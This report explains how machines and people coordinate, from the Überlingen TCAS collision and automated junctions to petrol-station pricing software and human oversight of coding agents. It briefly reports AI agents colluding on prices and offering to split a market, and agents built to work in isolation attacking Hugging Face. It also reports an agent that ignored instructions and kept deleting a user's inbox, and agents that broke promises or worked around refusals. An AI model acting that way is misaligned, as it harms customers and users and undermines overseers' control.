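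The four amounts can't simply be added up, even if one experiment measured them all, because one cause can lead to another. The people who stopped asking GPT-5.2 about its baskets may have started with a good attitude. They lost patience after the agent failed to understand them, and once they stopped asking, they had no way to establish what its descriptions meant.

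## What has happened where machines and people share airspace, roads and markets?

Machines already coordinate with each other and with people in settings where failure can kill people or lose money. Aircraft carry units that coordinate to avoid collisions, automated cars drive among human drivers, and petrol stations use software to set prices. Nobody designed these settings as experiments, so it is harder to tell what caused a good or bad result. But they include things that the laboratory tests leave out, such as tired staff, contradictory rules and paying customers.

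### How two aircraft agree to part

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer with its own radio that works independently of ground equipment. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. Every second, it recalculates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point. At cruising height, the unit announces "traffic, traffic" when that time falls below 48 seconds. If the time falls below 35 seconds and the aircraft would still pass too close, it advises the pilots to climb or descend.

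Two aircraft on a collision course face a spreading problem, because they are safe only if they do different things. If their collision-avoidance units each applied the same rule without communicating, they might send both aircraft the same way, so the units exchange messages so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. They normally send the higher aircraft up and the lower one down, which keeps the paths from crossing. If both units still choose the same direction, the one whose aircraft has the higher identification number switches. This is the same remedy as numbering the copies of an AI agent, and it works because every manufacturer builds in the same rule.

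The units only give advice, and the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre. The software assumes that they will start within five seconds and soon reach 1,500 feet a minute. Each unit thus has a very simple partner model, in which both crews follow its advice.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, in airspace managed by controllers in Zurich.

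| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both units announce traffic, with the aircraft about 10 nautical miles apart |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The units advise the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advice to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
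| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit advises a steeper descent, and its crew complies |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit advises a steeper climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The two machines had coordinated correctly. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 25 feet each second. If each crew had taken ten seconds to reach that rate, each aircraft would have moved about 650 feet in the remaining 26 seconds, and the two would have passed about 1,300 feet apart.

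The controller's instruction could also have worked. He had told only the Tupolev to change altitude, and it had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical distance between the aircraft for each combination of choices.

| | Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Tupolev obeys its unit and climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing stays level, as the controller expects** | 1,100 feet | 650 feet |
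| **Boeing obeys its unit and descends** | 0 feet | 1,300 feet |

The fatal combination was each crew following a different source of advice. Obeying the controller and obeying the TCAS units were both workable conventions, like driving on the left and driving on the right, but each protected a crew only if the other crew followed it too. The BFU similarly argues that TCAS makes sense only if crews all over the world rely on it.

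### Why the Tupolev's crew descended

The crew had reasons to trust the controller. Its flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The controller had also spoken first, so the crew was already descending when TCAS advised it to climb. His second instruction mentioned traffic at 36,000 feet, which seemed to confirm that descending was safe. The controller did not know that the Boeing had begun to descend. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not already told it to descend.

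However, the same manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to the unit's advice. International rules were no clearer. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvres opposite to the advice but dealt mainly with technical specifications. The document on flight procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" and did not cover conflicts between the advice and a controller's instructions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its advice when the two conflicted.

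The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS advice in a simulator, but the Tupolev's pilots had not, because their airline had no simulator with the equipment. The airline said they had never received such advice in flight either. The copilot, who sat behind the others and had no official role on that flight, was the only person in the Tupolev's cockpit who openly questioned the descent.

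One controller in Zurich was doing the work of several people while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode, which removed the visual warning of a conflict, and the main telephone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone Zurich while the controller there moved between two screens to deal with a delayed Airbus. He should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier to keep the required distance between the aircraft. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

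### What the machines could not change

The units could reverse their advice only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advice, and at least four had to remain. The predicted distance between the aircraft also had to be greater in the new direction, and they had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in that direction already. According to the BFU, these limits prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other vertically, so the units never reversed their advice.

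The units therefore kept giving advice based on a joint plan that one crew had already abandoned. The Boeing's unit advised a steeper descent although the Tupolev was also descending, and the Tupolev's unit kept advising a climb. Better prediction of the Tupolev's path might have helped, as might a rule for reversing the advice when both aircraft were descending. Version 7.1 of the software later added such a rule.

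The controller also did not learn what the units had advised. The equipment could send this information to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated the function. The crews could only report it by radio, and the Boeing's crew could not do so at first because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency.

In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule makes crews more predictable to the machines and to each other without changing their skill.

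Überlingen is therefore weak evidence that people are inherently unpredictable. The Tupolev's crew acted in an orderly way, following conflicting rules and using information that the TCAS units lacked. Someone who had read the manual and heard the controller could reasonably have expected the descent, but not with certainty, because the manual also prohibited it. A single accident can't show how often crews ignored TCAS advice, and investigators studied this one because it ended so badly.

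### Junctions without traffic lights

Cars at a junction face a similar spreading problem, because they must not occupy the same space at the same time. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed that automated cars should book their way across:

- The car's software sends the junction a request with its arrival time, speed, size and ability to brake and accelerate.
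- The junction's computer divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and checks which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
- If no other car has booked any of those tiles for the same moment, the computer confirms the booking. Otherwise it refuses and the car slows down and tries again.
- A car may enter only with a booking and must keep to its terms.

The basic version handles requests from cars in the order it receives them. In a simulation with three lanes in each of four directions, the average delay never exceeded 0.35 seconds, even in heavy traffic. The cars never have to predict each other's movements because the junction's computer resolves every conflict before they arrive. This resembles the free communication that makes team planning easier, but each car shares only information relevant to the junction.

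Human drivers can't time their arrival to a fraction of a second, so Dresner and Stone added traffic lights for them to their intersection reservation system. Automated cars may still cross on red if they can reserve a path that avoids the parts of the intersection set aside for cars with a green light. With 50% or 10% human drivers, delays were only modestly shorter than with ordinary traffic lights. Dresner and Stone acknowledge that the system offers little advantage when many drivers are human.

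Queues help to explain why a few human drivers matter so much. An automated car with permission to cross on red still has to wait if a car ahead of it has a human driver. If *h* is the share of human drivers and *k* cars are ahead in the lane, the chance that all of them are automated is

(1 − *h*)^*k*

With five cars ahead, that chance is 3% when half of all drivers are human, 59% at 10%, 77% at 5% and 95% at 1%. Most of the benefit therefore arrives only when human drivers have nearly disappeared. (This assumes that human and automated cars mix at random.)

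When no more than about 10% of drivers are human, the junction can switch to giving one lane at a time a green light. This leaves more of the junction free for automated cars and sharply reduces the average delay. But human drivers can't take part in the automated cars' arrangement, and at a junction with twelve lanes they may have to wait while the other eleven take their turns. In heavy traffic, the simulated human drivers still waited less than they would have at ordinary lights, but in light traffic they waited longer, so the lower average came partly at their expense.

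The simulated human drivers could not make bookings, but they drove predictably, so none of this loss came from erratic behaviour. They were programs that kept two seconds behind the car in front, followed their lanes exactly as the automated cars did, and always stopped at a red light if they could. Real drivers would also hesitate and make mistakes, and the simulation does not measure how much that would add to the loss.

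### The price of precision

A breakdown is also dangerous in closely timed traffic. In normal operation, the automated cars had to ignore sensor readings of other cars in the junction, because a planned near miss looks just like an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone tested what happened when one car suddenly stopped. If the junction took no action, the others kept driving into the wreckage, and in the larger junctions more than 70 cars crashed on average.

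Having the junction refuse new bookings and broadcast an emergency signal could reduce this to one or two. The cars then started to trust their sensors again, and those that could stop before entering did. This result assumes that the junction learns of the crash immediately.

In the simulations, pile-ups were smaller when 5% of drivers were human. Dresner and Stone attribute this to the wider margins human drivers are given at the junction, and to human drivers not entering blindly. Both explanations make sense, but the simulations with human drivers also had only a third as much traffic, which would alone mean fewer cars to crash. The comparison therefore can't show that human drivers made the junction safer.

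Later research did little to close the gap between simulation and ordinary roads. *Technical Report* (2022), which documents a simulator for junctions with mixed traffic, notes that many schemes proposed since 2008 ignore human drivers or rely on simulations too simple to reveal much about real traffic.

### Automated cars in ordinary traffic

Automated cars on public roads use the same lights and lanes as human drivers, so their safety record measures how well machines fit into a system built for people. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis in four American cities up to January 2025. Counting only crashes with a reported injury, the taxis had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at junctions than the researchers estimated for human drivers over the same distance, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

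The figures for human drivers came from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes. Kusano and colleagues counted every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it, and did the same for human drivers. This avoids arguments about blame, but the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars with worn brakes, so the gap does not show how Waymo compares with a careful person in a new car. The researchers worked for Waymo, although the study passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

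Official reports can't easily replace such a study. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but the reports don't include how many miles the cars drove without crashing, so a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars.

Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) examined 26 accidents from the early years of automated-car testing in California. Most were rear-end collisions, usually with a conventional car running into the automated one. Human drivers may have had trouble predicting when the automated car would brake. But any car that often stops in city traffic is likely to get hit from behind. These were also test cars with safety drivers, so the pattern may not hold for today's driverless taxis.

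Waymo's results suggest that safe coordination is possible despite the complications of human behaviour. They do not show that its cars predict people accurately, since a car can avoid many crashes by leaving large gaps and giving way. Similarly, the merging car described earlier could avoid every bad merge by never merging. Crash rates do not measure the delays that such caution may cause other drivers.

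### When coordination costs customers money

In a market, sellers who coordinate well can harm all their customers. Suppose two shops each pay 10 for a product, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, splitting equally if the prices match. If both charge 15, each shop earns 250 a day. A shop that cuts its price to 14 attracts all the customers and earns 400 a day until its rival matches the cut, after which each earns 200.

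If the rival takes a day to respond, the shop gains 150 and loses it over the next three days. If the rival responds within an hour, the shop gains about 6 and loses it within the next three hours. Fast matching removes most of the incentive to cut prices, so customers keep paying 15 for something that costs the shops 10. The shops don't need to agree to this, as long as each expects the other to react.

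Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for such an effect among German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (working paper 2020; *Journal of Political Economy* 2024). Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

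In the working paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins (the selling price minus the cost of the fuel) by an average of 9% after adopting the software. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted it but rose by 28% when both did. A 28% rise would increase a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents.

A station might buy the software because business is already improving, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. Assad and colleagues reduced this problem by predicting each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software elsewhere. They also found no increase in margins at stations without local competitors. If the software had raised margins just by judging demand better, those stations should have gained too.

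The increase did not begin until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, but the researchers could not inspect them. The method can also misclassify stations, for example if a new manager starts changing prices more often.

### Matching prices without talking

Every seller in Anthropic's pricing test was an AI agent, so there is no doubt about who was using software. All the agents paid the same wholesale price. They fixed minimum prices when they had a private channel and matched listed prices when they did not. In the first round with a private channel, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margin and offered to divide the market into niches.

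Anthropic calls both results collusion. The evidence is much stronger for the first, because the agents put their agreement in writing. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with the same costs should also end up with identical prices if they compete fiercely. In the example of the two shops, prices could match at 15 or at just over 10. How far the price stays above cost distinguishes collusion from competition, and Anthropic does not report this for the test without a channel.

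The test also included no human sellers, so it can't show that agents collude more readily than people do. Anthropic suspects that the agents colluded partly because they reason alike and so lack the differences that normally drive competition. That would explain why they matched prices without talking, but a public list of prices makes matching easy for any seller, human or machine.

Less coordination would have been better for the customers. A person who set prices erratically might have broken the pattern and saved them money. The attack on Hugging Face likewise harmed outsiders because the agents worked together readily.

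### What each setting can say about cause

The petrol stations come closest to the three-way comparison that the original claim requires, since in some pairs of neighbours neither station used software, in some one did and in some both did. Pairs in which both used software earned higher margins than mixed pairs or pairs without software, and mixed pairs gained nothing from it. This doesn't establish that human unpredictability is the cause, because data on margins can't separate slow reactions from erratic ones. A manager who changed her price at eight every morning would be perfectly predictable but still too slow to discourage a rival from undercutting her.

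Dresner and Stone wrote the rules for every driver at their simulated junctions, so the cause of the lost performance is certain. Adding predictable but less precise drivers who couldn't book a crossing removed most of the benefit of booking. This shows that a mixed system can do much worse even when the human drivers in it are predictable, but not that real junctions lose performance for this reason alone.

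The crash statistics come from real roads, but they only compare automated cars with human drivers in traffic where most drivers are human. No city has nearly all of its cars automated, so the statistics can't show whether removing the remaining human drivers would make the roads safer still. Differences in vehicles, speed and caution may also account for part of Waymo's advantage.

Überlingen has the most detailed record of causes among these cases, but it is the weakest basis for generalising. The recordings show second by second what information each person and machine had. The onboard units' advice would very probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction would probably also have separated them if the Boeing had stayed level, so removing either the controller or the onboard units could have prevented this collision.

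## How should multi-agent systems be designed and tested when people take part?

The crews at Überlingen received advice from a controller and from machines, but the controller and the machines could not exchange information. Designers can prevent such conflicting advice by keeping people out of the machines' work, limiting where people and machines interact, or helping them work as full partners. The table compares these options for the engineer and her coding agents.

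| | Keep apart | Narrow interface | Full partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The agents write and test both features in a sealed copy of the program | The agents work alone but stop for her at fixed points, such as before a merge | She and the agents edit the same files and divide the work as they go |
| What it asks of her | To set limits beforehand and judge the result | To give a considered answer when an agent stops | To keep track of what each agent knows, does and gets wrong |
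| What it costs | Upkeep of the limits, and the loss of what only she knows | Waiting time, and approvals that may become routine | Her attention throughout |
| When it suits | Work that tests can check and she can easily undo | Long stretches of machine work with a few decisions that need her | Goals that change during the work |

Keeping people and machines apart preserves the machines' speed, as at the simulated junction where cars booked their crossings. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Separation can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation attacked Hugging Face.

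A narrow interface saves the most time when the AI steps follow one another. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a model by Demirer and others in which a firm joins neighbouring AI steps into a chain, so that a person checks only the final output. If five steps each take ten minutes to check, checking only the last saves 40 minutes. But if each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain succeeds only 77% of the time, and when it fails the person has to find the step that went wrong. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. In the model, better AI may therefore change little until it is reliable enough for longer chains, at which point firms reorganise the work quite suddenly.

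A full partnership requires much more of both people and AI systems. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into human teams and a workshop with 70 participants. Members of good teams share expectations about the task and know who knows what, so they can take a question straight to the right colleague. Trust also changes with experience. For example, a developer checks an assistant's work more closely after an error and less closely after a run of successes. People find it harder to judge how much to trust an AI system, because it has no reputation or familiar role to help them interpret its mistakes.

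Chen and colleagues also give a condition for a worthwhile partnership, which they call complementarity. In the notation used earlier, it is roughly

S(AI, person) > max[S(AI alone), S(person alone)]

If an agent scores 80 alone, an engineer scores 70 alone and together they score 75, the engineer would do better to leave the task to the agent, unless the score omits something she cares about. Training the agent with varied partners can help the pair score higher than either would alone.

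### Making agents observable, predictable and directable

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for building robots that work as teammates. It requires that people working closely with a machine can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change its course.

Many agents fail the first requirement when they ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. The system could make the agent observable by first running the command on a copy of the files and showing the engineer the result, for example that it deletes 214 files, three of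 which have no backup.

However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that greater transparency did not always make oversight easier. Chen and colleagues similarly note that explanations do not reliably help people tell when an AI system will fail.

An agent becomes more predictable if it announces its limits and a program enforces them. Enforcement is necessary because the coding agents in *CooperBench* often broke their promises. For example, each agent could list the files it intends to change, and the repository could reject its changes to any others. An engineer could then edit the remaining files without checking what the agents were doing. Rules can also make people more predictable, as ICAO's did after the Überlingen collision by telling pilots which instructions to follow.

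An agent may not follow instructions, so people need another way to control it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. A stop button that withdraws the agent's access to the files would work whether or not the agent followed instructions.

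### Working at a speed people can manage

Suppose that 80 agents each ask the engineer one question every two hours, and she needs two minutes to answer each question. She would get 40 questions an hour, which would take 80 minutes to answer. With 30 agents, she would spend 30 minutes of each hour answering questions, which is possible but leaves her little time to concentrate on anything else. The designer therefore has to match the number of questions to the time she has.

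One way to do this is to set checkpoints, where the agents stop before or after a substantial piece of work. Plans make good checkpoints. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors, since someone may reject a good plan because she wants something different.

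What two fast agents write in ten minutes takes the engineer 43 minutes to read. She can read a 200-word summary in less than a minute, but an agent writing it might leave out something she needs to know. A program could compile the critical facts, such as which tests the agents have switched off, directly from the record.

An agent should wait for a person's answer before taking an action that is hard to undo, and it should not treat silence as approval. It can do other work in the meantime. If a step is easy to reverse, the agent can make a guess, record it and continue, so an engineer who answers an hour late only has to correct the guess.

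### When approval becomes routine

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show that users are careless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it.

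Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the idea that approval becomes a habit. But habit explains only part of the problem, because about five in six testers missed the danger even early in a session.

An automatic check caught 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People rejected only six commands that the check missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total only slightly in this test, to 943.

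These figures come from Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real users.

Yan tested three ways for people to give an AI assistant permission to act. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading bank transactions. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

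| | Approve every action | A model decides what to refer | Set rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules led to fewer requests but offered the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly put off the decision. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The study compared whole designs, so it cannot show why the approval rates differed.

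Receiving fewer requests did not make people in the second group stricter either. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to them, and they approved nearly half. Some approvals may have been deliberate. In the first group, for example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might be happy for it to do.

The evidence for these differences is uneven. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison. The difference between that group and the second group was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

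People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic usage study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted it more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which works only if they can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time.

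An agent should not treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If the engineer keeps approving only because she is behind schedule, an agent that learns from her approvals could wrongly conclude that she wants fewer checks.

### Moving coordination out of the agents

Each agent in a group has to choose its own action and predict what the group as a whole will do. Some researchers want a separate program to make that prediction, much as the computer at the simulated junction did.

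Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment on dividing a project's budget among several agents. In one version, another agent set the division directly. In the other, it only estimated how much each task's quality would improve with more money, and an ordinary algorithm calculated the best division. The second version preserved more of the quality the agents achieved with an unlimited budget, and its advantage grew as the budget became tighter and the project harder. The agents were reasonably good at predicting what each task needed, but less good at turning those predictions into the best division.

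Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, propose a layer that also works without a central controller. Each agent sends its neighbours its decision along with a "sensitivity", a statement of how that decision would change if conditions did. For example, a shop ordering 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Software running alongside each agent combines these statements into a small set of shared guides, such as a target stock level:

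θᵢ(next round) = θᵢ(this round) + Agg(sⱼ)

Here θᵢ is agent i's current guides, sⱼ is the sensitivity neighbour j sent, and Agg is the rule that combines the statements of all agent i's neighbours. Agg can be a numerical formula or a language model that reads the statements. Agent i sees the updated guides before it decides again.

*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, describes a test of this method in which six identical agents played Fishbanks, a game where companies fish the same waters. Each agent tried to maximise its own catch over 35 rounds. The agents exchanged decisions and reasoning in ordinary messages in both versions of the test, and in one version they also used the protocol.

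Both groups of agents quickly overfished, reducing the stock from roughly 2,500 to under 200. The agents using ordinary messages cut back at different times, and the stock stayed at 29. Those using the protocol cut back together, and the stock recovered to 701. Total profit was $44,100 with the protocol and $25,324 without it.

The original paper reports a weaker result from a different set-up, with 12 agents, eight seasons and five runs. The protocol kept the fishery above its viability threshold for two seasons longer, but the stock still collapsed. The paper's general description of its method is inconsistent with this set-up, giving five to eight agents and 20 rounds. The protocol probably helped in both versions, but the recovery appears only in the later article, which does not give the number of runs.

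Chopra and colleagues also tested the protocol on the Beer Game, in which four companies in a supply chain tend to turn a small change in demand into large swings in orders. It reduced total costs from $7,300 to $4,251. When a numerical rule replaced the language model that combined the sensitivities, costs still fell to $4,680, so most of the saving did not depend on the model's extra reasoning.

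All the agents in the paper ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and stronger models may need less help. Chopra and colleagues also assume that agents report their sensitivities honestly. This is a serious limitation in a game like Fishbanks, where a company could profit by promising restraint and then sending out more boats.

No people took part in the paper's tests, but the method could suit teams of people and agents. The engineer could write once that she will review the backup feature first if the release moves to Friday. The layer could pass this on to the agents while she is away, so they would need fewer messages from her. Somebody would still have to test whether people can accurately describe their future choices.

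### A test plan

To learn how an agent will perform in a mixed team, a developer should test it with a copy of itself, unfamiliar agents, simulated users and people, keeping the tasks, time limit and scoring the same. For the coding task, the unfamiliar agent could be one of similar skill from another company, the simulated user could be a language model playing the engineer, and the people should be working engineers. Each party should also do the task alone where possible.

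Test participants should differ as real users do, including in language, age and experience, and the developer should report results for each group. Some participants should return for several sessions, because trust and habits change. For this reason, Chen and colleagues argue for judging whole interactions. An answer that pleases a user now may later lead her to rely too much on the agent.

Success rates don't show how a team deals with mistakes. Suppose agent A makes a serious error in 20% of tasks and never recovers, while agent B makes one in 40% and recovers from half of them with its partner's help. Both succeed 80% of the time. But B depends on a partner who notices errors, so it would do worse with someone who approves everything.

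To measure how well a team recovers from mistakes, testers can plant the same error, such as opening the wrong customer's reservation, at the same point in each task. They then record who notices, how long the correction takes and whether the team undoes the damage. They should also ask participants whether they got what they wanted, since automatic scores often differ from participants' own judgements.

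Testers should also evaluate simulated users, which are too polite and cooperative. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it. They also group tasks by difficulty before comparing success rates, so that errors on easy and hard tasks can't cancel out. On this measure, the agent's results with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its results with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.1 between separate groups of people. GPT-4o came close to reproducing the agent's success rate with people even though it wrote very differently from them, so testers should report separately how well a simulator matches people's success rates and how well it matches their writing.

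The most useful check when choosing an agent is whether the candidates rank in the same order when their partners change. In one of the Overcooked studies, the agent that scored highest with artificial partners scored lowest with people.

### How many conversations are enough?

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded about 78% of the time with the easiest simulated customers and 64% with people. To detect such a difference, a test needs enough conversations to distinguish it from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of conversations needed in each condition is then approximately

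n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 0.78 and 0.64, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.172 + 0.230) / 0.0196 ≈ 160

Detecting smaller differences takes far more conversations. The table assumes that a developer compares two agents by having each talk with people, and pays $10 per conversation, which is what Yan paid for sessions of about 11 minutes.

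| Success rates to tell apart | Conversations per agent | Payments for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 78% and 64% | 160 | $3,200 |
| 78% and 70% | 470 | $9,400 |
| 78% and 73% | 1,160 | $23,200 |

Working engineers would cost much more, and their tasks could take hours.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If each person takes part in several, their patience and knowledge affect all of them. With m conversations per person and a correlation of r between them, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. If m is 5 and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so the first comparison needs about 225 conversations per agent from 45 people.

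Testing every agent this thoroughly with people would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes easy and hard cases. The developer then reports whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same.

How much this saves depends on how close the agents are, because a small human check can confirm a large lead but can't reliably choose between agents of similar quality. With 50 human conversations each, an agent with a true success rate of 78% would outscore one with a rate of 64% about 94% of the time, although the difference would often not be statistically significant. If the second agent's true rate were 73%, the better agent would outscore it only about 72% of the time.

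The check should also include a few agents that did badly in simulation, because one of them may work better with people than the top scorers do.
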